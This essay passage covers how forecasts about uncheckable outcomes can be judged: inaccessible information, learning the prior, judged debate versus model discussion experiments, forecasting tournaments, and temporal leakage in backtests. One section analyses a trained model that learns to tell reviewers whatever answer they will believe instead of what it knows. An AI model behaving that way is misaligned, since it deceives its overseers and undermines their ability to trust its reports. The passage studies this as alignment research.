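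*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but has never discovered Newton's laws. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets accurately. It has presumably learned something equivalent to the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law off its millions of weights. They could also train it to describe the law in words, but since they don't know the law, they could reward only descriptions that sound plausible, and many of those would be false.

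Christiano calls this kind of knowledge inaccessible information. He defines it by elimination, starting with two ways people can access what a model knows.

One option is to check an answer directly. The ministry can check a prediction of tomorrow's withdrawals tomorrow evening. It can also check a prediction of what savers would do under some other condition if it can create that condition in an experiment. Being able to check a kind of answer even once during training is enough for Christiano's purposes.

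The other route is transfer, where a model that has learned to answer questions people can check may also answer some that they can't. Suppose developers train a model to predict the next minute, hour and day. If the simplest way to do this were a complete physical simulation of the world, the model could run the same simulation for a year and make long forecasts without extra training.

Information that neither route can reach is inaccessible. In Christiano's examples, which Flint reproduces, what Alice will say is accessible, but what she is thinking is not. What will happen tomorrow is accessible, while what will happen in a year may not be, "depending on whether models transfer to long horizons". Christiano thought relying on such transfer was risky, and said he did not know whether long-term predictions were accessible. Nobody can check these predictions during training, so they depend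 on transfer, and whether it works has to be tested by experiment.

### Saying what the trainer will believe

The ministry might train its oracle to be honest on questions people can check and hope it stays honest on the rest. Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, considers an AI system that trades shares for its owner. If it buys a share because it expects a merger, the owner wants it to mention the merger. So the owner trains it on a large set of questions that people can reliably answer.

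At least two policies would do well in this training. The system could report what it has learned, or it could predict which answer the trainer will accept. The two policies give the same answers to questions people can check, but they may differ on the next twenty years of banking. The second policy would then give the ministry whatever forecast its reviewers found most believable.

Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the second policy. First, if the people who supply the answers make predictable mistakes, a system that copies them scores better than an honest one. Second, a system that already predicts people, as any system that forecasts bank runs must, can use the same ability to predict its reviewers, but to report honestly it may need something extra that turns what it has learned into words.

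Asking for detailed and consistent answers would not solve this, since a capable model can also predict which details will seem consistent. Christiano had the impression that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about AI safety expect honesty to be more natural for a model to learn. They may be right, but the ministry could not tell from the oracle's answers which policy it had learned.

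The ministry could instead ask only questions it can check, such as what next week's deposits will be, and base its decisions on the answers. Christiano compared this to a company that decides everything by quick tests of easily measured results. Such a company would use up everything it could not measure, including its customers' goodwill.

He concluded that debate and amplification were unlikely to be enough on their own, because a capable model would eventually know things that people could not reach by breaking a question into smaller ones. But he knew of no method that did better on this problem, and still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available. Flint argued more broadly that people must look inside a model and understand how it works to know whether it is honest. He pointed out that engineers design aeroplanes and microwave ovens from parts they understand, and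 asked why AI should be different. Christiano replied that designed AI systems were, for now, doing much worse than trained ones.

### Learning the prior

About a month after raising the objection, Christiano proposed an answer called learning the prior. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Barnes (2021), who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, renamed it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* and used a set of dog photographs to explain the problem.

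All the huskies in the training photographs are standing on snow. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the photographs, but the second fails when a husky stands on grass. A person would choose the first rule because of what they already believe about dogs and photographs.

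A record of bank runs could mislead a network in the same way. If every run in the record happened at a bank with many branches, a network might treat having many branches as a warning sign and miss a run at an online bank. Few people would make that mistake. But people can't read millions of cases, so they need another way to learn from the record.

Christiano introduced his method with an example from forecasting. One set of data holds forecasting questions from the last few years with their answers, and another holds questions about the coming years that matter for planning. If the first set were small, someone could study it and then forecast the second. For a large set, he proposed searching for a few pages of background text, called *Z*, that would serve a forecaster almost as well as having studied the whole record. *Z* might contain some rules for extending trends, a few assumptions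 about how banks work, and estimates of important quantities. The method has four steps:

1. People read a candidate *Z* and judge how plausible it is before they consider the record. This gives Prior(*Z*).
2. People assume that *Z* is true, look at the facts of a past case, *x*, and say how probable each possible outcome is. A model, *f*, learns to predict their answers, so they need to judge only a sample of the cases.
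3. A computer searches for the *Z* with the highest value of log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y*|*x*, *Z*). Here *y* is what actually happened in a case, and the sum covers every case in the record.
4. People take the winning *Z* and use it to forecast some of the new questions. Another model learns to imitate these forecasts and answers the rest.

People therefore decide what the past implies about the future, one case at a time. The models only have to imitate people on more questions of the same kind, which is what machine learning does best. An oracle rewarded for plausible explanations could make up one that had nothing to do with its forecast, but *Z* scores well only if people who rely on it give high probabilities to what happened.

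### Two theories of bank runs

Suppose the search has produced two candidates. Under *Z*<sub>B</sub>, savers run when a bank reports heavy losses. Under *Z*<sub>A</sub>, losses matter little, and runs start when a few large depositors who know each other hold most of the money. Reviewers give *Z*<sub>B</sub> a prior of 0.2 and *Z*<sub>A</sub> a prior of 0.02. But people who assume *Z*<sub>A</sub> give a probability of 0.8 to what happened in each past case, while those who assume *Z*<sub>B</sub> give it only 0.6.

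With natural logarithms, the scores are as follows. The higher score, meaning the one closer to zero, wins.

| Past cases | Score of *Z*<sub>A</sub> | Score of *Z*<sub>B</sub> | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3.91 | −1.61 | *Z*<sub>B</sub> |
| 5 | −5.03 | −4.16 | *Z*<sub>B</sub> |
| 20 | −8.37 | −11.83 | *Z*<sub>A</sub> |

*Z*<sub>B</sub> starts with a tenfold advantage, and each case divides that advantage by 0.8/0.6, or four-thirds. *Z*<sub>A</sub> takes the lead at the ninth case. After twenty cases it leads by a factor of about 32, even though reviewers found it unlikely at first.

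Five cases are too few to justify ignoring *Z*<sub>A</sub>, which would still have a 30% chance of being right if these were the only two candidates. If *Z*<sub>A</sub> implies a 70% chance of a run on Monday and *Z*<sub>B</sub> implies 20%, the ministry should work with about 35%. Christiano wanted *Z* to express this kind of uncertainty instead of naming a single theory. Barnes shows that if *Z* does so, the method gives the same result as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

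The ministry could probably find nine past scares at banks. But its other question covers the next twenty years, and nine separate cases of that length would require 180 years of one country's history or pooled records from several countries. With fewer than nine cases, the choice between the two theories would depend on the reviewers' first impressions. The formula also treats every case as independent evidence. If all twenty banks got into trouble in the same panic, they might count for little more than one case, which would not justify choosing *Z*<sub>A</sub>.

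### How hard it is to find Z and read it

Christiano saw from the start that the search might be too inefficient. Developers will train an ordinary network on the record instead unless the search is nearly as efficient. In ordinary training, a computer can calculate which small change to each weight would improve the result, but it cannot do the same for changes to a text. Christiano and Barnes suggested that people could propose candidates for *Z* and a model could learn to imitate their proposals.

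Proposing candidates has since become much easier. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of how language models discover hypotheses, reports that models can easily produce hypotheses in plain language. Evaluating them is still difficult, partly because plain language is ambiguous. In one test it describes, experts wrote 1,200 pairs of facts and rules, and researchers compared the models' rules with the experts' wording. This comparison works only when somebody already knows the rule. Learning the prior has a better test, because it scores *Z* on outcomes, but two people could still make different forecasts from the same *Z*.

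Christiano also worried early on that someone who has just read a few pages will not forecast as well as someone who has practised forecasting from the record for years. He suggested letting *Z* grow to the size of a library, with debate or amplification to help people use it. Two debaters could argue about what *Z* implies for this bank and quote the relevant passages, and the judge would read only those passages.

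That might work for forecasting from *Z*, since a forecast about one bank probably depends on a small part of the library. But somebody also has to judge how plausible the whole library is. If it contained a thousand independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 1 in 23,000. Real statements about banks are not independent, so the true figure depends on how they are connected, and a person can think about only a few statements at a time.

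Checking the statements in pairs would not be enough to tell a possible *Z* from an impossible one. Suppose the bank has four equally likely futures. The first statement is true in futures 1 and 2, the second in futures 1 and 3, and the third in futures 2 and 3. Any two of them have a 25% chance of being true together, but all three can never be true together. If the third statement were instead true only in future 1, every pair would still have a 25% chance, but so would all three together.

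Some knowledge may not be expressible in text. Barnes gives the example of a blind person who has to identify dogs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to find an edge or an ear by doing calculations on the pixels, one at a time. It would be much easier to give the person a neural network with labelled parts, so that they could tell when the part for floppy ears was active. *Z* could be a network like this.

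But the labels might be wrong. Someone could label the part of the network that detects snow as a husky detector, and the network would do just as well on the training photographs. Barnes hopes people would notice the mistake from how the parts connect, since a husky detector should respond to ears and fur. It's harder to say what a detector of nervous savers should respond to. Barnes concedes it is unclear what kind of labels would let a person use everything a network knows, and describes the idea as more a research proposal than an algorithm.

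By June 2021, Christiano had himself become more doubtful. He thought *Z* would sometimes need neural networks to translate between a model's internal representations and human language. Developers would have to train the translator, and it might learn to output what its trainers would believe, which is one of the problems learning the prior was supposed to avoid.

### When the best explanation leaves out familiar ideas

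Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, supposed that all these technical problems were solved and that AI assistants, trained by methods such as debate and amplification, helped people to understand the world as quickly as possible. Even these assistants might fall behind a network trained only to predict. In their example, training a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources than training one that predicts its shape.

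Learning the prior might close this gap, because it searches directly for the background knowledge that gives the best predictions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call it "even more speculative" than debate and amplification. They worry mainly that the best *Z* might not contain the ideas people care about. They imagine an AI system that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never mention what any individual believes or wants.

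A ministry with such a *Z* might get excellent forecasts of withdrawals, because it can observe withdrawals. But if nothing in *Z* corresponded to a sound bank or a frightened saver, the ministry could not use it to find out whether the bank was sound or what savers feared. Christiano, Cotra and Xu did not think this was necessarily hopeless, because people could study how *Z* produced its predictions and might recognise familiar things in it much faster than they could have discovered *Z* themselves. But the three researchers could not yet describe how people would know that they had matched the parts of *Z* to the right ideas.

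## Do debate and discussion make forecasts more accurate?

Researchers use the word "debate" for two activities, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. The first is the oversight method, in which two opponents argue before a judge. The second is "multi-agent debate", in which several models answer the same question, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. "Discussion" is a better word for the second, because it has no judge or winner.

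If the finance ministry asks three models about the bank and lets them discuss their answers, their forecast may improve, as a committee's might. But this depends on all three trying to be accurate. Debate is supposed to protect the ministry even when one debater is trying to mislead it, and a good discussion among sincere forecasters is not evidence that debate can do this.

### Judged debates with known answers

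The best-known experiments with judged debate, from 2023 and 2024, used reading comprehension. Debaters read a long passage that the judge could not see and quoted from it to support their answers. Julian Michael's group and Akbir Khan's group found that judges could do better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Zachary Kenton's group found smaller gains on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews these results and suggests that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better.

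Debaters can still help by finding evidence. If a ministry had one night to read ten thousand pages of bank filings, debaters could quote the relevant page, but the filings wouldn't show what savers will do on Monday.

Elasky and colleagues' own experiment, from May 2026, used no hidden text. It tested whether debate gives better reward labels, the verdicts of "right" or "wrong" that developers use to train a model. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers could check its verdict by running the program or comparing the answer with the correct one. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairs of models.

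Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. The score weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of summarising it. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Elasky and colleagues could not say which condition mattered more, because there were only five pairs and the unsuccessful ones met neither condition.

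Rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This is weak evidence about the long, branching debates Irving and colleagues had in mind, because these judges could examine the whole solution without needing the debate to narrow it down. The experiment is better evidence for having a second model criticise an answer once.

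A forecast would probably fail the second condition. If the critic says a program gives the wrong result for a certain input, the judge can work through that input, but the judge has no such test for a claim that 70% is too high a probability for a run on Monday. The first condition is also hard to establish, because nobody can measure whether the critic is the better forecaster until enough outcomes are known. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will help with tasks such as long-range planning, but they did not test this.

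### Forecasters who read each other's reasons

Discussion is easier to test on forecasts because researchers can score the group before and after it. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, did this with 202 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as geopolitics, economics and technology, taken from a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. All the questions had resolved by the time of the analysis, but the models' training data ended before the questions were published, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

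The experiment used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all among the best models available in late 2025. Each group had three models. Each model first gave a probability and its reasons without seeing the others' work. The models then read all three forecasts, criticised the reasoning and gave new probabilities. The group's forecast was the median of the three new probabilities.

Some groups contained one of each model, while others contained three copies of the same model. For each question, Schneider and Schramm also had a model extract up to three pieces of background information from comments on the website. In some groups every member received all the information, and in others each member received a different piece.

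The measure of accuracy was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | Change | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
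| Different models | Divided up | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided up | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Discussion helped the groups made up of different models, though the gain was statistically significant only when the models all had the same information. That gain of 0.020, about 4%, is like raising the probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The ministry would be unlikely to change its decision if its oracles went from 61% to 62% after a discussion.

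The evidence for even this small gain is not strong. A p-value of 0.017 means a difference at least this large would turn up about once in 60 experiments if discussion had no effect. But Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests and did not correct for the number of tests. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

Copies of one model did slightly worse after discussion, although the change could be chance. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies share the same training and so make the same mistakes, which means they have nothing new to tell each other. (The paper describes this sample in one place as 606 groups and elsewhere in a way that implies about 202. The published test statistics fit the smaller number.)

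The table also shows that, given the same information, groups of different models scored better than groups of copies even before discussion (0.501 against 0.525). Nobody tested whether this difference was significant, but it is slightly larger than the gain from discussion. A ministry could get this advantage by asking models from three companies and taking the middle answer.

Schneider and Schramm had expected discussion to work by pooling information, which should have given the larger gain to groups whose members each had different information. Those groups did not gain more, but the information may not have been useful. In a further test, models with all the background information did not forecast significantly better than models with none. The experiment therefore leaves open whether discussion would help forecasters who each know something important.

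### Giving the forecasters different evidence

A study from July 2026 took up that question. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, argue that forecasters who read the same documents make the same mistakes, and that averaging cannot remove a mistake they share. If three forecasts have errors of equal variance σ², and any two errors have correlation *r*, the error of their average has variance

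σ²(1 + 2*r*)/3.

When *r* is 1, averaging three forecasts is no better than using one. Averaging removes a third of the variance when *r* is 0.5 and two-thirds when *r* is 0. In the researchers' simplified model, making half of the evidence private lowers *r* from 1 to 0.5. However, each forecaster then sees less evidence and may make larger errors alone.

They tested the idea on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Each question came with up to 30 documents that the researchers had collected before the market resolved. The method has five steps:

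1. A program ranks the documents by relevance and gives the top half to all three forecasters, which are copies of one model.
2. It deals out the remaining documents so that no two forecasters get the same one.
3. Each forecaster gives a probability and its reasons.
4. Each reads the others' probabilities and reasons, and revises its own forecast.
5. The program combines the three forecasts, giving more weight to those further from 50%.

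The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Discussion improved the score from 0.206 to 0.178, and the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% rose from 74.1% to 77.9%. When forecasters exchanged probabilities without reasons, the score was 0.211, so seeing another forecaster's probability was not enough to produce the same improvement.

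Li and colleagues conclude that discussion works because forecasters have different evidence, but the score they base this on is well within the standard method's normal variation. A version in which everyone saw all the documents scored 0.193, compared with 0.178 for the standard method. However, 0.178 was a good run, since the standard method averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Their finding that a third round of discussion made forecasts worse has the same problem, as that version scored 0.196.

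The evidence that discussion itself helps is stronger. With DeepSeek-V3.2, discussion improved the average score from 0.184 to 0.163, a change much larger than the variation between runs. With Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, the score improved only from 0.209 to 0.204. These results also suggest that Schneider and Schramm's disappointing result for copies of one model may not hold when each copy has different information to report.

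The last step, combining the forecasts, would be dangerous in a contest because debaters rewarded for winning would soon learn to exaggerate. Suppose two forecasters give the bank a 60% chance of a run and the third gives 95%. A plain average is 72%, but the researchers' formula gives 92% because it puts much more weight on the extreme forecast. This worked on the Polymarket questions because extreme forecasts were usually right. The most extreme quarter were on the correct side of 50% in 94.7% of cases, compared with 62.7% for the least extreme quarter. But those forecasters gained nothing by exaggerating.

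### Arguments that leave the answers unchanged

Models can also produce a convincing discussion in which hardly any answer changes. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, put 50 political and social questions to committees of two or three models. The questions came from opinion surveys and had no correct answers. Each model chose an option, and then the models replied to one another. Before each reply, Qian's program told the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

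The instructions strongly affected how much the models said they agreed. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the committee, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet Qian found that models chose the same option in their first and last answers in more than 92% of cases, whether the committee was made up of different models or copies of one.

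Counting how often a model switches options could miss a model that keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it. Qian checked for this in two models whose internal probabilities were available. The probability of the chosen option was close to 100% and barely changed after a challenge. One of the models did become less willing to endorse its earlier explanation, but it kept its conclusion.

Qian did not measure whether discussion improved the answers, and it is often reasonable to keep one's view on a question of opinion. But the ministry's question about whether to guarantee the deposits is also partly a matter of opinion. If officials ask three models to argue about it, the models might argue fiercely only because they were asked to. Officials would learn more by recording each model's recommendation before and after the argument and looking at which reasons changed it.

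### Four months of argument about the next century

The questions in these experiments either resolved soon enough for researchers to score the answers or had no answer at all. The largest test of persuasion on distant outcomes was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. They forecast both short-range events and threats to humanity over many decades.

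The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which participants deliberated in four stages. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had a reason to persuade others, as in a judged debate, but only towards more accurate forecasts.

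Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI.

This lasting disagreement is strange if both sides were weighing evidence well. When two people respect each other's judgement and learn that they disagree, each should normally take that as a sign that they may be wrong and move towards the other's view. Either the participants did not respect each other's judgement that much, or their forecasts rested on beliefs that four months of argument could not change. In both cases, a judge listening to them would have had to choose between two groups of capable people who had already heard each other's best arguments.

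The organisers also hoped that short-range questions would help with that choice. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, one aim was to find out whether people who forecast well over a few years make different long-range forecasts from people who don't. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall.

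That result gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the next century. Even if one group had clearly forecast better, its long-term view could be wrong, because someone who predicts the next three years well may have a poor theory of the next eighty.

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and published the results in 2024. The 22 participants included a group worried about AI, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics, who put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their long-range forecasts. Again, neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

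The ministry could use the same method on its twenty-year question. Suppose one adviser expects the guarantee to make banks reckless and another does not. Officials could ask what each expects to see within two years, such as faster growth in risky lending, instead of asking them to agree. The answers would not settle the forecast tonight, but officials would know what to watch and when to reconsider.

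### Advice without an answer key

Some advice never gets a clear outcome, even after decades, so researchers usually have to test it by comparing it with expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety research proposals. Choosing a research project is a little like choosing a policy, since both depend on guesses about what will happen and nobody sees what the rejected option would have achieved.

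Ten safety researchers scored 135 model-written proposals on a five-point scale. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team then selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while being strongly confident about both. The "correct" answer for each pair is the proposal that this researcher preferred.

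The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of cases. The other models, some of which scored about 41%, could not be distinguished from random guessing. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting and scored 48% at low effort.

The team estimates that people would score 77%. This figure measures how often the scores of other researchers, who were not in the same discussion, favoured the same proposal, not how often people choose the better research project. A model would lose marks for pointing out a weakness that all ten researchers had missed.

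The figure also applies only to pairs where somebody had a strong preference. Across all judgements before any discussion or selection, researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not improve this, as agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49% afterwards. Among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure comes from only about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be luck. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise when they had good reason to be confident.

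Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about earlier work. Discussion can clear up both. But the most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. These expectations are forecasts, so the researchers could not look up the answers during the discussion. In another 21% of cases, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, a disagreement that no later event would settle.

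The researchers spent about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more discussing it. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More time would probably have reduced the misreadings. It would less clearly have changed the researchers' expectations, since four months barely changed the views of the participants in the tournament.

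### Putting a forecast before a judge

None of these experiments asked a judge to decide between two debaters about an event whose outcome was still unknown, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment. The judged debates used questions with known answers. The discussions used the questions closest to those that cannot be checked before acting, but they had no judge and no dishonest participant.

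A direct test would be fairly simple for short-range questions. A judge would give one probability unaided, a second after hearing a single adviser, and a third after hearing a debate, and the researchers would score all three once the outcome was known. They could use past events, as Schneider and Schramm did, as long as neither the debaters nor the judge could find out the result.

It would be harder to make a debater lie in a forecasting experiment. In the reading experiments, one debater could be told to defend an answer the researchers knew was wrong. Before a bank fails or survives, nobody knows which debater is defending the wrong answer, and if the true chance of a run is 50%, both may have good arguments. Researchers could instead tell one debater to push the judge's probability as high as possible, whatever the evidence, and then measure how far the judge's forecasts moved and whether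 an honest opponent brought them back.

The test would also need between about 270 and 1,100 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.020 improvement in a judge's log loss from debate. This assumes that the effect of debate varies from question to question as much as the effect of discussion did in Schneider and Schramm's groups of different models. A forecasting website can supply that many questions within a few years, but forecasts about the next twenty years of banking could not be scored until 2046.

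## What can stand in for an outcome that has not arrived?

If the finance ministry can't wait until 2046 to see how good its oracle's twenty-year forecast was, it has to judge the forecast by something else. The obvious substitute is the oracle's record on questions that have already resolved. The ministry could also compare the forecast with the oracle's later ones or with other forecasters' answers, or check whether the oracle's answers to related questions are consistent.

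### A record on short-range questions

Hurricanes are close to the ideal case for relying on a track record. An AI system can predict a storm's path every few hours, and within days forecasters know how far off each prediction was. There are many storms, and predicting a storm's path doesn't change it. Forecasts of the same storm tend to share mistakes, so a thousand forecasts provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests. But after a few seasons, a coastal town has good grounds for deciding whether to trust the system.

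AI systems now have a growing record on political and economic questions too. Much of it comes from a test described in *ForecastBench* (2024), in which forecasters give probabilities for a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In 2024, expert human forecasters did better than the best language model. By July 2026, several AI systems had scores so close to the superforecasters' that the difference could easily be chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models that search for recent news and break each question into smaller ones.

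The superforecasters in this comparison last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with the superforecasters' performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair.

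The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem by giving AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions at the same time. A typical question from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer. But AI systems took the top two places in another competition, the Metaculus Cup, in early September, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

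So the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people over a few months, but part of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Some ForecastBench questions are ones that people are already betting on, and for these it shows forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown and that none clearly beat it. A system that copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top. A ministry that asks about a run in the middle of the night may have no market price to show its oracle.

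The ministry would still learn a lot from an oracle's record on a few hundred questions like "Will this bank's deposits fall by more than 5% this month?", but it should check that the questions are independent. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a forecaster can guess one result, such as who will win an election, base all its other forecasts on that guess, and look brilliant if it is right. Likewise, a hundred correct forecasts about banks may all follow from one correct guess about interest rates.

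### Tests on past questions

Building a record in real time is slow, so researchers also train and test models on questions whose answers they know. For example, they test a model by giving it a question from 2023, trying to limit it to information from before the question was asked, and comparing the probability it gives with what happened. In training, they also adjust the model to improve its score. This gives them thousands of scored forecasts in an afternoon, but only if the model had no access to the answers.

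The choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose researchers in 2026 include the question "Will this country rescue another bank before 2040?" because they already know the answer. The answer must be yes, since nobody could know before 2040 that it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and at least 10% in another, had resolved before their deadlines.

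Search engines leak answers too, even when restricted to older pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked only for pages from before 2020. One result had the wrong date. Another explained how the US Electoral College works. Few people would have connected that subject with January 6 before the attack on the Capitol in 2021, and the search engine's results reflected the connection made afterwards.

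Training on past questions has a similar problem. If researchers train a model on which banks the state rescued in 2009 and then train it to predict the panic of 2008, the earlier training already contains information about the answer. They can put the questions in date order, but then the model always predicts events right after training on what happened just before them. Paleka and colleagues note that this does not train it well to forecast events further ahead.

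A small leak can do a lot of damage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), the leaked forecast is a mixture of an honest forecast and the true outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is the share of the answer that leaked, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an oracle's honest forecast would have been a 30% chance of a bank run, and the run happened. Its Brier score, the squared error, would have been 0.49. If half the answer leaked, the forecast rises to 65% and the score falls to about 0.12. This is three-quarters of the improvement the oracle would get from knowing the outcome.

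The usual check for memorisation compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended. A sudden drop would suggest that the model had memorised the earlier answers. But Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models using only events from after their training ended, and four still showed such a drop. Those four could not have memorised the outcomes. They did better on the earlier events because their knowledge of the world was more up to date for those events.

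Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can never separate leakage from fresh knowledge or from skill. Researchers need further evidence, which they can get by comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events in question, or by looking for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the date when training ended, since real skill should fade gradually. When Zhang and Stadie used such methods on real models, they found one sign of leakage. In five other models that looked suspicious under the usual check, they found none that was statistically significant. Past questions can therefore be useful, but a ministry should ask how the developers checked them for leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after a given day, so it isn't enough for developers to have told the model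 to ignore later events.

### From months to decades

ForecastBench avoids leakage by waiting for questions to resolve, so it mostly measures short-range skill. Evidence about twenty-year forecasting has to come from forecasts made decades ago, and there is very little of it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed forecasts of ten years or more and found that most were too vague to score and few included probabilities.

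The best exception is a study of human forecasters. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a small number of people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the 25 years had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). This table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The "average rate" columns show the score from giving every country the same probability, equal to how often the event happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

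| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: average rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: average rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but those of nuclear weapons specialists were still somewhat informative at 25 years. On average, the specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else, and at 25 years nobody's border forecasts were much better than simply predicting the average rate.

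These results give some hope for long-range forecasting, but they rest on few events and few specialists. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and only 15 participants counted as nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. A banking system can look stable for fifteen years and then collapse in a week, so the question about the guarantee may be harder to forecast than either of those subjects.

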